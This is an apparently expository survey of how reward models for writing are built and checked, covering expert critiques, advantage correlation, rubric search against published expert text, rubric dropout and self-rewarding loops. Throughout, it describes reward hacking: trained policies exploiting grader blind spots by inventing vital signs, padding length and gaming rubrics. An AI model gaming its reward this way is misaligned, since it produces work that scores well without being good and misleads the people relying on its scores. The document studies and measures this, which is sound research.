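Human experts may prefer writing comments to choosing between close scores, such as 63 and 66 out of 100. Ye and Benton therefore tried context distillation, which learns from the expert's critique alone. The grader reads a story together with the critique and writes its own grading. They discard any grading that mentions the critique, then train the grader to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. This worked as well as training on full gradings with the same number of expert samples.

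In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept the scores and discarded the critiques. They added a layer to the grader that predicted the expert's score as a single number, and trained it on as many gradings as the full-text version that used the most. Each update sharply improved the grader's agreement with the expert, but every time, the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps, or 12,800 stories.

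Ye and Benton conclude that the full critiques make the reward model more robust. That is probably right, but the experiment changed two things at once. The model trained only on scores did not see the expert's reasons, and it also did not write out its own before scoring. Testing a model that learned only from scores but still wrote out its reasoning would show how much each change mattered. Work on generative reward models suggests that both might matter, since a model can learn to reach correct verdicts for poor reasons.

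### Advantage correlation

Developers would like to know whether a reward model is any good before they spend computation training against it. Ye and Benton's measure follows from a simple approximation of what a training step does. Suppose that a small step changes the probability of each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ in proportion to the advantage the reward model gives it:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, P(y \mid x)\, A_R(x,y),$$

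where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $A_R$ is the advantage under the reward model. The average expert score $J$ then changes by

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[S_E(x,y)\, A_R(x,y)\big] = \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_E(x,y)\, A_R(x,y)\big].$$

$S_E$ is the expert's score and $A_E$ is the advantage under that score. The two expectations are equal because the advantages $A_R$ average to zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's average score doesn't change the expectation. If outputs that the reward model scores above average also tend to be above average for the expert, the expert's score should rise.

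*Advantage correlation* puts this on a scale from −1 to 1 by dividing by the spread of each set of advantages, then averaging over prompts:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_E A_R \mid x]}{\sigma(A_E \mid x)\,\sigma(A_R \mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose an expert gives four stories on one topic 60, 50, 40 and 30 points, and the reward model gives them 80, 85, 75 and 70. The expert's advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the reward model's are 2.5, 7.5, −2.5 and −7.5. Their products add up to 200. The squares add up to 500 for the expert and 125 for the reward model, so the correlation is $200/\sqrt{500 \times 125} = 0.8$. The reward model scores every story far higher than the expert does, but this does no harm because only differences within the group affect training.

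Among reward models made in the same way, such as two rubrics, the one with the higher correlation was usually better to train against. But Ye and Benton found that measuring the correlation precisely takes on the order of 1,000 expert gradings, which is why they used 800 stories to compare rubrics.

### Why a positive correlation can precede a decline

In several later rounds of rubric training, the advantage correlation was positive while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton also tracked a more exact estimate, based on the actual update to the policy's parameters, but it nearly always predicted improvement, even when the score was falling. They suspect this is because good changes come gradually, whereas incoherence, invented details or runaway length can ruin many stories at once.

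Part of the problem is that the correlation gives every prompt equal weight. Suppose the stories on one topic differ little, with a standard deviation of 2 points on both scales and a correlation of 0.6, while the stories on another differ a lot, with a standard deviation of 8 points on both scales and a correlation of −0.2. The average correlation is 0.2, but the products of the advantages average $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ on the first topic and $-0.2 \times 64 = -12.8$ on the second. By the formula for $\Delta J$, a step on both topics would therefore lower the expert's score.

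A correlation, like an agreement rate, describes only the outputs that researchers sampled. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this limit to define reward hacking as a case where the reward model correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, but the policy trained on that model earns less true reward than the starting policy did. In one example, average traffic speed correlates with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, so speed looks like a reasonable reward.

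A short calculation shows why distance matters. Let $g$ be the rise in the reward model's average score and $h$ the rise in true quality, each in standard deviations of the starting policy's outputs. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two on those outputs. The part of the score unrelated to true quality has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and training can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Here $\chi^2$ is a measure of distance from the starting policy, similar in purpose to the KL divergence. It follows that

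$$h \ge \frac{g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, $g = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, true quality must rise by at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8 \approx 0.38$ standard deviations. If the policy moves further, to $\chi^2 = 9$, and the score rises by 1.6, the bound is $(1.6 - 1.8)/0.8 = -0.25$, so true quality may have fallen. This worst-case bound explains the remedy in *Correlated Proxies*, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes as keeping a policy close to its starting point when the correlation is weak.

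Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, add a term for what happens near the top of the reward model's range. For a small KL divergence $K$, they show that the gain in human ratings is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK.$$

The coefficient $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation times the standard deviation of human-rated quality. The coefficient $B$ is

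$$B = \mathbb{E}[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3],$$

where $J$ is an output's human rating relative to the average and $Z$ is its reward score in standard deviations from the mean. The main part of $B$ is negative if outputs with extreme scores, whether high or low, tend to be worse than average. The rest corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore lead to different results. With the invented values $A = 0.5$ and $B = -1$, the correlation alone predicts a gain of 0.16 at $K = 0.10$, while both terms together predict 0.06.

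Choi and colleagues tested the formula on datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. Including $B$ reduced the average prediction error by 6 to 34 per cent. But most of their tests stopped at $K = 0.10$ and a few went up to 0.20, while picking the higher-scoring of two outputs gives a KL divergence of about 0.19. The formula can improve a forecast for the first few steps of training, but it can't predict when a run of several hundred steps will collapse.

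### Which outputs to show the expert

When experts can critique only a few outputs, choosing the ones that the reward model seems to get wrong may be no better than choosing at random. Ye and Benton tested two such methods, and neither produced better prompts for the grader than random selection. One picked the outputs whose scores varied most when the weak grader graded them ten times, and the other picked those on which the weak grader and the expert disagreed most. The choice of outputs mattered less than random variation between rubrics, since two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more in performance than the selection methods did on average.

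Picking outputs by disagreement also saves no expert time, because the expert has to grade every candidate before anyone can rank them. The researchers chose from only about 100 outputs, and a pool that small would usually miss a rare error.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, found that selection matters a great deal for rare errors. They proved that the loss from training on an imperfect reward model, compared with training on the true reward, is at most

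$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\, C\, V.$$

$V$ is the variance of the reward model's remaining error on the kind of outputs the expert labelled, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The factor $C$ is large if training could make some output far more common than it was among the labelled ones. In the earlier example, training raises the frequency of a flaw from one output in 1,000 to 13 per cent, so $C$ is at least about 130 if the expert labels the starting policy's outputs.

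One method trains a trial policy against the current reward model and samples its outputs, keeping the less probable ones more often. An expert labels these outputs, and the developer corrects the reward model before the real training begins. The method assumes that the reward model is already fairly accurate, which a developer usually can't check.

In one test, a policy wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The reward model favoured complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. A language model again stood in for the experts, here physicians, and labelled eight notes. Another model then used the labelled notes to revise the reward model's rubric.

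| After 128 training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight labels on the untrained policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight labels on notes chosen by the new method | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The eight well-chosen labels prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than the untrained policy's. This also helps reconcile the two studies. The clinical grader had one large, specific blind spot that a single sentence in a rubric could correct, while Ye and Benton's story grader fell short in many small ways that no rubric fully corrected. Their loop also collects critiques after the policy has trained against the reward model, so even a random sample contains the faults that training has made common. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that a random sample isn't always enough, because when a reward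 model overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts, the most overrated kind crowds out the rest. Sampling that favours less probable outputs brings the others back.

### Reward models trained on writers' edits

For creative writing, there is good evidence from real experts, though not from a full training loop. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses a collection of 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by professional writers. An edit serves as a critique because it shows which phrases the writer objected to and what would have been better. The collection also includes quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing.

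Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and tested them on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. Their best model, a fairly small one that outputs only a score or a choice, averaged 74 per cent across the five sources. With instructions alone, GPT-4o scored 41 per cent, which is worse than chance, partly because it preferred AI writing to human writing. Adding five examples raised its score to 54 per cent, but more examples didn't help. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but Ye and Benton later also found that examples in a prompt helped little.

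The model's accuracy varied widely around its 74 per cent average. It was right on 99.8 per cent of pairs that contrast human writing with AI imitations, and a commercial detector of AI text got all of these right. When people had written both passages, the model was right 67 per cent of the time. On 1,959 comparisons labelled by ordinary chatbot users instead of experts, it scored 51 per cent, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues' EnGRICH method, which trains on ordinary people's critiques, reached 65 per cent on this last set. The model seems to have learned from the writers' edits what professional writers dislike in AI prose, which isn't the same as what most users prefer.

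Nine professional writers then tested the reward model on new material. For each of 100 drafts, an editing model produced 20 revisions. The writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision with the highest reward score, all short enough to read closely. On average, they ranked the highest-scoring revision 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26, where 1 is best. Writers preferred the higher-scoring of two passages only 55 per cent of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80 per cent of the time when they differed by more than 3 points.

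Picking the best of 20 gives a KL divergence of only about 2, so it changes the output distribution much less than reinforcement learning does. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a reward model that predicted bare scores failed within 200 steps of training. Chakrabarty and colleagues' best reward model also predicts bare scores, along with choices, but they did not train a policy against it, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it would hold up better.

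Their study does offer some support for using reasons. A language model wrote explanations for each pair, modelled on a few by professional writers. Adding these explanations to the training data of a 70-billion-parameter model raised its average from 58 per cent to between 67 and 70 per cent, depending on how they were used.

Because the model was trained only on AI paragraphs and improved versions of them, it also had no basis for rewarding much better writing. To score published authors, the researchers had to add 180 paragraphs by published writers and assign the scores themselves, giving 10 to award winners and 7.5 to the others. A loop that collects critiques only of its own policy's stories could have the same problem with much better stories.

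### What real critiques would cost

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 to rank ten sets of three passages. A critique of a 1,000-word story takes about as much reading as one set. At $10 each, the 3,000 gradings behind the rubrics would cost $30,000. The cheapest fine-tuning run, with three updates, would need 7,500 gradings and cost $75,000, compared with $1.5 million for direct training on about 150,000 expert scores. Even so, 7,500 critiques at 15 minutes each would take 1,875 hours, about a year of full-time work for one editor.

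Policy training would also have to pause while the editors worked. Ten editors each writing 20 critiques a day would need seven and a half working days for every update. In that time they might tire or change their standards, and they would disagree with each other. Opus's scores were noisy, but they all came from one model with one set of instructions, so averaging enough of them gives a stable target. Ten editors might need to write more critiques to teach a reward model the same amount.

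Li and colleagues provide some evidence that critiques by real people can work at this scale. They used the same 60,000 comparisons throughout and included human critiques for none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. The reward model's accuracy and the quality of its reasons rose with each increase, although all the critiques were written before training began.

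## Learning rubrics that rank expert writing above model writing

Developers can also learn from experts without paying for new critiques, because editors, reviewers and prize committees have already picked out some of the best published writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use such writing in place of new judgements. They assume that an expert's passage is better than a model's version of the same passage, and search for rubrics that score the expert's version higher. No expert rates anything between rounds, unlike in Ye and Benton's loop, so the result depends heavily on whether the assumption is true.

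### Judges that preferred the model's version

The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They then asked a language model which version was better, showing it each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge.

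Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, the model's section scored higher every time. Ordinary rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so a section that crammed in a summary of the whole paper scored well, while the human authors lost marks for details they had left out on purpose.

These results don't prove the judges wrong, since the model's sections might have been better. But other studies have compared such judges with people. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while an automatic judge gave them an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means odds of about 280,000 to one that the judge would prefer GPT-5.2's review. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity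 in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, but a language model strongly favoured the AI stories. It gave every AI story full marks for originality and several other qualities, so a policy trained on those scores would have nothing to learn from.

Judges seem to do better when models wrote both texts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used a language model to compare machine-written research reports. The model agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time, although the test covered only ten pairs. A developer who checks a judge only on model outputs could therefore miss its bias against human writing.

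### Revising the instructions for writing rubrics

The Meta team calls its method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR). It learns a *meta-prompt*, a set of instructions a language model follows to write a rubric for each new task. The model reads the paper with one section removed and writes four to six weighted criteria for that section. A judge scores a version of the section from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average and reduces it if the version is much shorter or longer than the original.

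Let $R_m$ be the reward model that results from meta-prompt $m$. For a context $x$, let $y_E$ be the expert's text and $y_P$ the text written by the policy $P$. The search tries to maximize the average gap

$$G(m, P) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_m(x, y_E) - R_m(x, y_P)\big].$$

In each iteration, another language model, Kimi K2.6, received the current instructions, the average gap and a list of the training examples, starting with those where the expert did worst. For each example, the list included the names and weights of the criteria and the judge's one-line reason for each score. Kimi K2.6 then rewrote the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It didn't receive the passages, which should make it harder to exploit accidental signs of who wrote them. A length limit forced it to merge criteria instead of adding more each time.

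The first test used 32 examples from eight papers, with another 20 from five papers held out. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the competing sections and the rubrics, and also judged the sections. On the held-out papers, the human score minus the model score started at −4.2, became positive at the fourth of seven iterations and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. The average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so about three-quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections. The peak probably overstates the method's performance a little, because it is the best of several results on only five papers.

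The best meta-prompt rewards leaving things out. It gives 35 to 40 per cent of the weight to keeping each section to its own purpose, and a single detail that belongs elsewhere limits a criterion to 5 points out of 10. For abstracts, it forbids describing methods or giving results more exact than "broad gains". Many good abstracts break this rule. The abstract of *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, explains the paper's method and states its gains in percentages, which helps readers decide whether to read on. The rule may reflect how eight particular papers differed from Muse Spark's imitations more than it reflects what makes an abstract good.

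### The loop as a contest

The full loop alternates between improving the rubrics and improving the writer.

1. Search for a meta-prompt that widens the gap between the experts and the current policy.
2. Train the policy on the rubrics from this round and all earlier rounds.
3. Repeat until the search can no longer find a gap.

In symbols, the loop looks for

$$\min_P \max_m G(m, P),$$

and it stops at policy $P_k$ if $\max_m G(m, P_k)$ is zero or less. In practice, nobody can check every possible meta-prompt, so the loop stops when one particular search fails.

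Li, Jin and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 method that trains two networks against each other. The generator produces outputs such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In theory, training is complete when the discriminator can only guess. The discriminator may use any difference, including faint pixel patterns that no viewer would care about. A rubric is supposed to use only differences in quality, but the formula for $G$ doesn't require this. The only safeguards are the instructions to Kimi, the limited information it receives and the need to express each difference as a written criterion.

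RL-XAR also doesn't force the policy to match the experts. The policy only has to score well on the rubric and can end up scoring higher than the experts, whereas a GAN's generator has to reproduce the variety of the real examples.

### Results for papers

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 2,244 missing sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model judged its writing during training. They trained Qwen3.5-27B for two rounds and kept a third set of rubrics for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the tests, with scores scaled so that the human originals receive 10.

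| Writer | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds of training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the policy scored well above the human level on the round 1 rubrics, but its score fell sharply on the round 2 rubrics and did not improve on the round 3 rubrics. The second round of training reversed that drop and raised the round 3 score from 8.4 to 9.6. This rise is the table's best evidence of real improvement, because the policy never trained on the round 3 rubrics, which the search produced to expose the policy's remaining faults.

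Li, Jin and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score across the three rubric sets. Their Qwen policy comes first with 9.6, ahead of Claude 5.5 Opus with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score comes from the round 1 rubrics, which the Qwen policy trained on. The two are tied on the round 3 rubrics.

The rubrics in the round 2 column rank the untrained policy, Claude 5.5 Opus and GPT-5.6 above the human authors, even though the method is meant to rank experts highest. The search compared the authors only with the policy after one round of training, so it found what was wrong with that policy. This helped the next round of training, but it didn't produce a good general measure of academic writing.

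### Results for stories and Wikipedia articles

For stories, the policy read about 2,500 words of a public-domain novel and wrote the next 300. The researchers learned the rubrics from novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, favouring their less popular books, and removed passages that a model could recite from memory. After one round, the policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the next-best model, Claude 5 Opus. The ordinary rubrics had already scored the held-out human passages 0.16 points higher than Muse Spark's, so rubrics don't always start with the bias found on papers.

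The Wikipedia results were weak. The policy had to write a section of an article that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", and one round of training raised its score only from 2.7 to 4.0. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 and Claude 5.5 Opus scored 8.2. Li, Jin and colleagues think this is partly because the judge used in training was too weak for the task.

It seems more likely that the main reason was the policy's lack of knowledge than the judge. An encyclopedia section needs facts, and a rubric can reward a 27-billion-parameter model for including them but can't supply them. Claude 4.5 Haiku, another small model, scored only 2.9. The judge is probably not the main reason because it found less than half of GPT-5.6's gap in both tasks, yet training on stories worked well. With the learned Wikipedia rubrics, the training judge put expert text 1.10 points above Muse Spark's, while GPT-5.6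 put it 2.64 points above. With the story rubrics, the gaps were 2.22 and 4.52 points.

### Who compared the writing

The human evidence is 38 blind comparisons, all made by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and in 19 of 20 on stories. If the comparisons are independent, chance is very unlikely to explain these margins, although the true rates could plausibly be as low as 65 per cent for paper sections and 75 per cent for stories.

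Although the test was blind, the researchers knew which faults their rubrics targeted and could have recognized them in the writing. Their main complaint about the untrained policy was that it wrote a "mini-paper" instead of a section, which the rubrics penalize. The researchers didn't ask an editor who had never seen the rubrics, though one might still have agreed with them.

The comparisons also involved only the trained and untrained versions of Qwen. We have no human judgements of the trained policy against the experts' originals or Claude 5.5 Opus, so claims about how it compares with them rest entirely on rubric scores. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by claiming to have "solved the AI slop problem", meaning fluent but poor AI writing. The evidence supports the smaller claim that the method made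 a mid-sized model write much better than before.

### When the expert's text is not the better one

RL-XAR counts every pair as a win for the expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert's passage is better by 2 points in 80 per cent of pairs and worse by 2 points in the rest. A perfectly accurate rubric would find an average gap of

$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2.$$

A rubric that gave 2 points to anything that sounded human, and ignored quality, would produce a gap of 2 between expert and model writing. The search would choose it over an accurate rubric with a smaller gap. This problem gets worse as the policy improves. Once the policy writes as well as the experts, an accurate rubric has a gap of zero, so any rubric with a positive gap must be measuring something other than quality.

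Readers probably do not always prefer expert text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45 per cent of participants preferred research abstracts that a language model had edited, while 27 to 28 per cent preferred human-written ones and about as many preferred fully model-written ones. The preference for edited abstracts came mainly from participants who received information about authorship, so it may partly reflect their opinion of AI editing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters also tended to prefer scientific text that a model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement, although they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases.

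For fiction, whether expert writing ranks above model writing depends on the reader. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the preferences of 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the models had only been prompted, the trained readers favoured the human writing for quality by odds of about eight to one, while the other readers favoured the AI writing by odds of 1.8 to one. If the target concept is what trained readers value, "the expert is better" was a good approximation for those models. But readers preferred the output of models trained on authors' books to expert writing, so the approximation can fail after training, when the later rounds of RL-XAR depend on it.

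The Meta team's method of choosing expert papers raises another doubt. Muse Spark 1.1 rated the writing in 400 papers, and the team used the 13 highest-rated ones to learn and test the rubrics. With ordinary rubrics, the same model had given human sections less than half the score it gave its own. It may still rank human papers sensibly against each other, but no person confirmed that these 13 were excellent. The novels and Wikipedia articles are better choices because people had already recognized their quality.

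The search for paper rubrics used only 32 training pairs, so outside experts could have checked the assumption by judging them all blind in a day or two. The researchers could then have dropped the pairs in which the original lost.

### Quality or marks of authorship

Li, Jin and colleagues tested whether their rubrics measure quality by applying them to human papers of varying quality. The best-written papers scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's versions, average ones 0.95 and poorly written ones 0.37. This order suggests that the rubrics measure something related to quality, though Muse Spark supplied the quality ratings here too.

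But the rubrics rank even poorly written human papers above GPT-5.6's versions. Either GPT-5.6 writes these sections worse than weak human authors do, or some of the points reward signs of human authorship. If the weak papers are really no better than GPT-5.6's versions, signs of human authorship account for 0.37 of the 1.39-point gap, or about a quarter.

The style of the stories shows a different failure. Human sentences averaged 17 words, and the untrained policy's averaged 13. After training on the rubrics, the policy's sentences averaged 27 words, and it used about half as many paragraphs as the human authors. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a second score, calculated by a program:

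$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{rubric}} \times \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12} s_f.$$

Each $s_f$ compares one feature of the story, such as sentence length or the number of semicolons, with the original passage. It is 1 if the feature is within one standard deviation of the original and falls as the difference grows. With this change, sentences averaged 20 words and the number of paragraphs moved most of the way back to the human level. The rubric score was 8.2 with and without the change, so it did not reflect a difference in style that most readers would notice.

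The added score corrects that fault by explicitly rewarding resemblance to one author. A policy that wrote a good passage in long sentences would lose reward if the novelist had used short ones.

Developers could better separate quality from authorship by including pairs in which both writers are human, such as a prize-winning story and an ordinary published one. A rubric that measured only whether a human wrote the text would get about half of these pairs right. Developers could also pair the model-written paragraphs from Chakrabarty and colleagues with the versions edited by professional writers, because both versions started with a model.

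### What a closed gap can hide

When the search finds no gap, the policy may be as good as the experts, or the search may have failed. Li, Jin and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on which model rewrote the meta-prompt. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics that favoured the human sections, but Muse Spark struggled to do so. A team that used only Muse Spark might have concluded that there was no gap.

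A weak judge can cause the same mistake. On stories, stronger judges using the learned rubrics scored the human passages above Muse Spark's, but Qwen3.5-27B, using the same rubrics, scored the human passages an average of 0.55 points below Muse Spark's. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, the stopping rule could end the loop before any training.

The clearest example comes from a preliminary experiment that trained the story writer and the rubric generator together. The generator earned reward for widening the gap, and the writer for scoring well. The gap collapsed, which would normally mean that the work was finished, but the generator had stopped finding differences that the fixed rubrics from the earlier story experiment could still measure. On those rubrics, the writer scored 6.0, against 10 for the human originals and 8.2 for the policy trained in the ordinary way.

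Once the gap closes, it is therefore a good time to bring people back. Experts could compare the policy's passages with the originals without knowing which is which. If they still usually choose the originals, the developer needs a better rubric search or a stronger judge before training continues.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also fail by giving all good answers the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why this matters more than mistakes about bad answers. Suppose that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a faulty reward model gives out the same range of scores but in the wrong order. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of an answer that receives score $u$. After training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the average true quality is

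$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, an accurate reward model raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A model that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers still raises it to 0.90, to two decimal places, but a model that reverses the order of the better half raises it only to 0.60. Both faulty models rank 75 per cent of random pairs correctly, so their agreement rates would be identical.

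The starting policy rarely writes excellent answers, so the researchers took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone, then compared the two highest-scoring answers and revised the rubric to distinguish them. In one case, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a patient's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for recommending an urgent scan, which only one answer had done.

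On medical questions, a policy trained on the initial rubrics beat a stronger version of the same model 21.7 per cent of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of fairly good answers made little difference (22.4 per cent), while using one pair of great answers raised the win rate to 26.5 per cent. Using four pairs from a varied group of 16 strong models raised it to 34.4 per cent and delayed over-optimization. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

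On pairs of strong answers, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40 per cent to between 48 and 49 per cent after four refinements. Even the refined rubrics failed to pick the right answer in about half of these pairs, which are the cases that matter most. The figures count ties as errors, so a score below 50 per cent doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing.

This approach avoids one problem with RL-XAR. Models wrote both answers in every pair, so a rubric can't separate them by detecting a human author. But the approach depends on GPT-4.1 to decide which differences matter, so it can't correct a bias that GPT-4.1 shares with other judges. It may also be less useful for stories. The researchers left creative writing out of one of their general collections because different answers to such a prompt can be equally good.

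### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes how training uses a rubric and leaves its wording alone. At every training step, the method ignores a random share of the criteria. If $s_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 for the criteria kept at that step and 0 for the rest, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

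The same criteria apply to all answers to a prompt at a given step, so their scores remain comparable. The hope is that a superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a summary to earn a point for organization, will raise the score less reliably.

Yang and colleagues first measured the problem without dropout. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

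The table gives Sonnet's scores for that policy, in per cent, when training ignored about half of the criteria.

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score without dropout | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Best score with dropout | 31.5 | 69.8 |
| Average over steps 400–600 without dropout | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Average over steps 400–600 with dropout | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. A developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would do better than one who kept training with dropout, particularly on science questions. Dropout is therefore most useful when checks by a better judge are too rare to show when the decline begins.

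The medical gains are also uncertain, because most settings had only one run. With a smaller 4-billion-parameter policy, two dropout runs with the same settings averaged 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The 7-point gain on science is harder to attribute to luck. Ignoring 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. On medical questions, ignoring 60 per cent did slightly worse than ignoring none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

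Rubrics often repeat a requirement in several criteria. If three criteria share one requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a unit, which raised Sonnet's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three policy sizes.

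Expert-aligned rubrics would be a difficult case for this method. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, while RL-XAR's have four to six, and dropout always keeps at least three. The best meta-prompt from the first paper experiment also includes an instruction for the rubric writer to put the rules about each section's purpose into every criterion. Whichever criteria remained after dropout, the policy would still earn reward for obeying those rules, including the one against exact results in abstracts.

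## Loops in which the model grades itself

In the Meta team's loop, a published author's passage still determined what counted as better. Researchers have also built loops without such a reference, in which the policy grades its own outputs. People then take part only at the start, through the data that taught the model to grade, and at the end, if anyone checks the result. The method is cheap, and its inventors also hoped that a judge that improves along with the policy could surpass one trained on human labels alone.

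### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the best-known early version with Llama 2 70B, now long out of date. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. For the grading examples, people had only ranked the answers. A model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers as people had. Each round then had four steps.

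1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times on a five-point rubric covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the system averages the scores.
4. The highest and lowest scorers for each prompt form a pair. The model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

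| | After the human data | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgements, and Yuan and colleagues accept that the longer answers may explain part of the gain. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, but longer answers can impress people too.

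Most of the improvement in judging came from grading examples supplied by people. Before training on them, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. The examples added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-grading added 3 more. The test used old answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the judge handled the policy's own, longer answers. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, which compared the newest answers with the previous ones every 200 training steps. The researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop.

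Self-grading taught the model little that was new. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent over the two rounds, and its score on a test of factual questions fell from 35.5 to 31.9 per cent. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expected the gains to level off.

### Training the judge as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that the gains would level off because nothing in the loop trained the judge. They added a third role for the model, as a "meta-judge" of its own judgements. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. The system picked the answer whose scores varied most, and the model compared the judgements of that answer in pairs. An Elo-style calculation ranked the judgements, and the best and worst became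 a training pair for the judge.

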